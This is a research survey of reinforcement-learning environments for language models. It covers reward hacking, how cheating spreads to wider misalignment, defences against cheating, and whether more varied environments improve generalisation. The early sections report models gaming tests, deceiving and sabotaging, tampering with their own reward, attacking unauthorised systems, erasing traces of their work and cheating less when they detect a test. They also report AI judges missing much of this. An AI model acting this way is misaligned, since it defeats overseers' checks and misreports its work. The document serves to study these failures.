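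Builders had tried to break these environments before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. They also hadn't gone back to old environments after improving their checks.

### Does learned cheating spread?

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also behaves worse elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to deceive people and sabotage work, though nobody had trained it to do either.

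Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, a brief news summary, reports that training on human feedback improved the model's behaviour in chat but left it misaligned in coding and agent tasks. Adding a line to the system prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. This probably worked because a model that cheats with permission doesn't also learn to defy its instructions. Strict prompts against cheating increased the wider misbehaviour.

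This technique, called inoculation prompting, limits the damage from cheating but doesn't reliably stop it. In the Llama experiment with the faulty test, a model trained with a general instruction to hack still hacked about 50% of the time after the instruction was removed. Training with an instruction that described the exact hack reduced that rate to nearly 0%. But a builder must already know about the hack to write such an instruction, and could usually fix the environment instead.

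The hints in Anthropic's study made it somewhat artificial. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal practice by training a large Claude model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew were hackable. To get answers in simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, which it never did before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. But it behaved well when a test had no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research. The misbehaviour was therefore narrower than in the 2025 study and more closely tied to getting a good score.

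Results from open models are weaker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats the 2025 study with public models and environments. The models hacked consistently, but serious misbehaviour appeared in only some of the tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes trouble getting models to hack through RL at all, even with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that hacking learned on one problem doesn't readily carry over to others in Qwen 3 models. So the spread of cheating is real, but its size varies a lot between models, and the most alarming examples come from one company's models.

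### How builders defend their environments

The simplest defence is to hide the tests. In ImpossibleBench this cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models read the tests but not change them, performance on the solvable tasks recovered, but the models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests can also fail. One agent in Jain's audit got hold of the hidden tests and copied an expected error message into its code.

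To stop leaks, Jain's team deletes a repository's history before the agent starts and blocks all internet access except to package registries. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the future history from their environments too. But a package registry may carry a later release of the same library that includes the fix. Realistic desktops are even harder to seal. Anthropic points out that if builders block the terminal, a model may run code through the web browser's developer console.

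Blind solves, in which people attempt a task without seeing the answer, help catch impossible tasks and graders that reject correct work. They do little to reveal exploits, because an honest solver isn't looking for them. They also take an expert's time, and the lab has to trust the expert. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a lab can make sure its contractors are "not just using LLMs".

Builders also review the rollouts that score well. METR's methods have included flagging abnormally high scores and having an AI judge read the attempt. These judges miss much of the cheating on complex work. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short puzzles but only 42–65% on the repository tasks. In one case the judge accepted a model's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to replace that setting.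 Models may also remove the evidence. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that in METR's testing an internal OpenAI model added code to erase traces of how it had reached its answer.

Letting agents stop and ask for human help can reduce cheating on impossible tasks. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

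No single check catches everything, so builders test and repair the same environment repeatedly. One founder told Barber and Denain that protecting a grader against hacking takes "many many iterations". A repair can also make the problem worse. Prime Intellect's researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which should have discouraged the word "silver". The rule was so hard to follow that the honest score stopped improving, and the model turned to the bonus.

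Repairs also go out of date. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It has found that older models, given much more computing time and better instructions, can discover more of the hacks that newer models will use.

### Checking environments by the thousand

All this work is manageable for a few dozen environments. If the checks miss a serious flaw in 1% of environments, a collection of 100 has about one bad environment, while a collection the size of Alibaba's, with about 800,000, has about 8,000. A flaw in a replica application can affect hundreds of tasks. Because stronger models find new exploits, the builder has to recheck the whole collection with each new generation of models.

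Automation helps with volume but introduces the AI judges' mistakes, and human checking is hard to expand. One founder called "maintaining quality while scaling" the number one bottleneck and said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Another said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

Builders may have less reward hacking to prevent as models improve. Barber and Denain noted in early 2026 that models had become less prone to it over the preceding year. Later figures in *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, are consistent with this. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5%, respectively.

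Jain's results suggest the opposite. Closing the leaks in SWE-bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point but lowered the newer Opus 4.8's by 14. The drop did not grow this way across OpenAI's models. Both trends could be real, because newer Claude models may have learned to avoid blatant cheating, such as editing tests, while getting better at finding published answers. Programmers normally look up published answers unless someone forbids it.

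Some of the improvement may also depend on models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on environments with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, tests with an obvious trap will underestimate how much a model cheats when it sees no sign of a test.

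## Does training on more environments make models more capable?

In June 2025 the founders of Mechanize predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that RL would soon have a breakthrough comparable to GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers trained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each job. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could do many new jobs after seeing a few examples. The founders argued that RL was still at the earlier stage, because models trained in a few narrow environments did poorly outside them. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

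Barnett and colleagues estimated how much training this would take by how long a person would need to do the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. A run that used as much compute for RL as frontier labs use for pre-training would need about a thousand times R1's RL compute. If labs kept the same number of rollouts per task and passes through the data, the tasks would add up to about 6,000 years of work. Barnett and colleagues thought 10,000 years was the right order of magnitude, similar to the total effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

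The estimate is of task time, so it doesn't give the number of environments a lab needs. Six thousand years could mean 600 million five-minute problems or about 6 million eight-hour tasks. The estimate also measures only how much work would use up the compute, not how much a model would gain from that work.

To get that many tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training". The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The grader checks this by comparing the two programs' behaviour. Labs could start with small command-line encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. Barnett and colleagues admitted that good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely need to copy software exactly. They also doubted that the method would teach management or open-ended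 planning.

### Three meanings of "environment scaling"

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, point out that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different things:

- **More rollouts.** The model makes more attempts at the same tasks, such as another thousand attempts at the typedflow bug.
- **More tasks under the same rules.** The model gets new goals or starting points, such as other bugs to fix from the same command line.
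- **New environments with different rules.** The available actions, the way the software responds, what the model sees or the feedback it gets are different, as when it moves from a command line to a spreadsheet.

Zhang and colleagues count an environment as new only if its rules differ in a way that an agent could notice by acting. By this standard, most of the 800,000 environments that Alibaba's Qwen team built from GitHub are probably new tasks, since the model types similar commands into a similar terminal in all of them. Replication training would also mostly add tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that only new rules teach an agent to adapt to unfamiliar settings, though they concede that more tasks may be enough for an agent that always works in one setting.

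### More of the same has diminishing returns

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) introduced ScaleRL, a training recipe, along with a formula for predicting a model's pass rate from the compute spent on RL:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 40%, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches 50% after 1,000 GPU-hours, and has a $B$ of 1. The formula gives 58.2% at 10,000 GPU-hours, a gain of about 8 points, and 59.8% at 100,000, a further gain of less than 2 points.

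The pass rates came from 1,000 unseen problems of the same kind as the model's training problems. The curve therefore shows how a model improves at one mix of problems, not whether a new kind of environment would raise the ceiling. A bigger model can help. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a large model in the ScaleRL experiments used a sixth of the RL compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter one.

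Many training runs may also end before the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before then, a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, also fits well. Even under that formula, each additional point takes more compute than the last.

Adding more problems of the same kind doesn't necessarily help either. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set didn't improve it in proportion to its size.

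### The clearest test of environment count

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list, and in another it has to complete a Sudoku. The model can't run code, so it has to reason its way to the answer. When the model gets 90% of the problems right at the current level of difficulty, the environment adds a harder level.

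Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each, for a test of 2,500 problems. They then trained models on four collections drawn from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones:

| Environments | What the collection contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The above, plus division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | The above, plus 12 more, such as finding shortest paths and solving logic formulas |
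| 256 | The above, plus 240 more |

All four models tested, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion, did better on held-out environments as the collection of training environments grew. The training setup was the same throughout.

The experiment separates the effect of variety from the effect of volume unusually well. Models trained only on multiplication never ran out of data, because multiplication problems of rising difficulty can be generated without limit. They still did worse on unfamiliar problems than models trained on many skills.

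Difficulty mattered too. Zeng and colleagues also trained on the 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty that included every level the adaptive version had reached. The results were consistently worse, so even a large collection works less well when many of its problems are too easy or too hard.

The experiment has important limits. It used small models on puzzles without tools, which are very different from office work. It tested only one collection of each size. The single environment was multiplication, and a model trained on a richer one might have done better. Some held-out puzzles also closely resemble training puzzles. For example, the 256 environments include CountdownEqual and SkyscraperSumPuzzle, while the test includes CountdownClose and SkyscraperPuzzle. A larger collection is more likely to contain puzzles similar to those in the test, so part of the gain may come from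 practice on nearly the same puzzle.

In a separate run, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on established benchmarks in maths, coding and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model whose earlier RL training on about 136,000 problems had stopped producing much improvement. About 1,100 GPU-hours in the new environments raised its average score by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours.

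This is good evidence that practice on puzzles can improve other kinds of reasoning, and that a model can keep improving after it seems to have plateaued. It is weaker evidence that the number of environments matters. The new run also replaced familiar problems with fresh ones and adjusted their difficulty, so forty new environments might have produced much of the same gain.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared two training sets of 20,000 problems each. In one, every problem involved writing a program from examples of its behaviour. The other had 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 of each of three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. Training on the mixed set gave better results on maths, which was in neither set. On coding, it gave slightly worse results with one attempt at each problem and better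 results with ten.

Variety helped here without any extra training problems. But the single-type run used only program writing, so the benefit could have come from adding one especially useful type, such as predicting outputs, rather than from having four types.

### Skills often fail to transfer

The evidence from agents that act over many steps is less encouraging. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. These were WebShop, a simulated shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from Minecraft; ALFWorld, a text-based household; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores.

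| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the model's score there by about 41 points on average, but raised its scores in the other environments by an average of only 3.4 points. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 transfers between environments and fell in 5. Training in SearchQA improved WebShop scores the most, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box.

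The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to what will transfer in a larger one.

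Models trained in other environments had trouble transferring their skills to ALFWorld, which answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens" and gives no hint about what to do instead. Habits learned in ALFWorld also failed in other environments. In one SearchQA example, a model trained in ALFWorld kept repeating almost the same search until it ran out of attempts.

Training on a second environment could also make a model worse. The model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Training on all five environments together gave consistently good results in those five. That is useful to a lab that knows where its agents will work, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in an environment it wasn't trained on.

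### Variety in the software around the model

An agent interacts with its environment through a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results and manages its memory. BabyAI's effect on WebShop suggests that a model can become too dependent on receiving information in one way. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by varying the harness while keeping the tasks the same.

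Researchers made three versions of each of five parts of a harness, such as the instructions and the tool names, which gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. On 18 unseen harnesses, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with GRPO averaged 9.8 points more across three benchmarks than one trained with a single harness. It also did better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which works quite differently from the training harnesses.

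With the same amount of training, a model trained on the 18 chosen harnesses did better than one trained on all 243, even though the full set included the harnesses used in the test. It also did better than a model trained on 18 random harnesses, scoring 52.8 to 47.9 on one benchmark. With a fixed amount of training, a larger collection leaves less practice on each item, so which ones a lab picks can matter more than how many it has.

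Bai and colleagues treat changing the agent's tools or observations as separate from environment scaling, but by Zhang and colleagues' definition, either change creates a new environment. If so, labs may be able to get some of the benefit of new environments cheaply by changing the software around tasks they already own.

### What the labs' results can and can't establish

The controlled studies used small models, but the labs have evidence from large ones. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement attributed the model's post-training gains over Qwen3 primarily to "extensive scaling of virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The company illustrated this with the model's average ranking on five agent benchmarks and said it would publish more results in a technical report. On one of the five, Tool Decathlon, Qwen3.5 scored 38.3, compared with 18.8 for the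 earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The developers' explanation deserves weight because they know what they changed. But Alibaba Cloud also says they emphasised making the environments harder and more general. Qwen3.5 also had a new architecture and different pre-training, so the Tool Decathlon gain can't be credited to RL alone.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes something closer to an experiment, in which DeepSeek took a version of the model that had learned only from example solutions and gave it RL on synthetic agent tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use, so practice on artificial tasks carried over to different ones. But the experiment compared RL with no RL, not a small collection of tasks with a large one. Kourabi and Patel report that the full model trained on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, but we can't tell from that total how much worse the model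 would have been with half as many.

OpenAI's 18 months of progress on one base model has the same problem, because OpenAI also increased its RL compute over that time and presumably improved its methods and tasks.

Labs that add environments tend to change other things at the same time, because they choose new tasks for their difficulty and quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes building environments from employees' reports of the model's failures, and from coding sessions that were highly complex or that the model handled badly. A lab that doubles its collection this way also makes it harder and more realistic, and probably spends more compute on it. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes because, as *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out, the leading open-model developers publish neither their synthetic training data nor detailed accounts of how they made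 it.

### Will better environments speed up progress?

Even if environments cause much of the progress, building better ones may not speed it up. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, replying to people who thought labs had been training on poor environments and would leap ahead once they had good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the gains in late 2024 and 2025. Steady progress is the sum of many advances that each seem huge to the people working on them, so further improvements in environments help keep the trend going.

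Greenblatt disagrees with Mechanize's forecast mainly about the size of the effect. He counted perhaps two developments in about 20 years that massively broke the trend in AI: large-scale deep learning and, possibly, the scaling of pre-training that led to GPT-3. A "GPT-3 moment" for RL would be a third. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and that progress would be fast even on the existing trend, which implied that within three years models could do half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

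One objection is that labs had just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would come out of other work nearly as valuable. That reply assumes labs were already dividing their effort fairly well. A lab with too few researchers to test every promising idea could neglect a much better one for a while. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen but saw little public evidence that it had.

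Another objection is that models will soon build their own environments, making progress self-reinforcing. Greenblatt expected models to help with this work gradually more, and guessed in 2025 that they were about three years from building high-quality environments mostly by themselves. Software environments may come sooner. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash describes an agent that checks whether a GitHub project can run in a container, picks a starting point, designs complex tasks and writes the criteria for grading them. Other kinds of environment may take longer. Zeng and colleagues tried using frontier models to build their puzzle environments, but the models struggled to write clear instructions, reliable problem generators and robust graders.

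The Qwen3.5 and OpenAI results don't settle this dispute, because Greenblatt also expected large gains from environments. Only progress clearly above the earlier trend would be evidence against his view, and even that could have other causes.

### Fewer, better tasks

Two months after the GPT-3 article, Erdil and colleagues argued for spending thousands of dollars on each task. One reason was the cost of wasted compute. They also argued that, on a fixed budget, making more tasks means doing less work on each, so the tasks give a weaker reward signal and cover a narrower range of skills.

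This is hard to reconcile with the volume in the earlier forecast unless the tasks are very long. Six million eight-hour tasks would cost about $12 billion at $2,000 each. If each task took a person a month of working hours, about 300,000 tasks would add up to the same number of hours, and they would cost about $3 billion even at $10,000 each.

The experiments support part of the argument. Bai and colleagues got better results from 18 well-chosen harnesses than from 243. Sancaktar and colleagues found that training on 25,000 real problems and 20,000 synthetic ones beat training on 81,000 real ones on most coding measures. They also found that medium-difficulty problems gave the best balance between learning quickly and doing well on other problems.

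But these were mostly cheap, automatically generated tasks, which Erdil and colleagues expected labs to abandon. Zeng and colleagues' approach suggests a compromise in which skilled people build each environment and its grader, and software then generates the tasks. This works for Sudoku because a short program can check any answer. It is harder for a private-equity contract, where each new task may need new documents and an expert to decide what counts as correct. A weak grader would also leave more room for reward hacking there.
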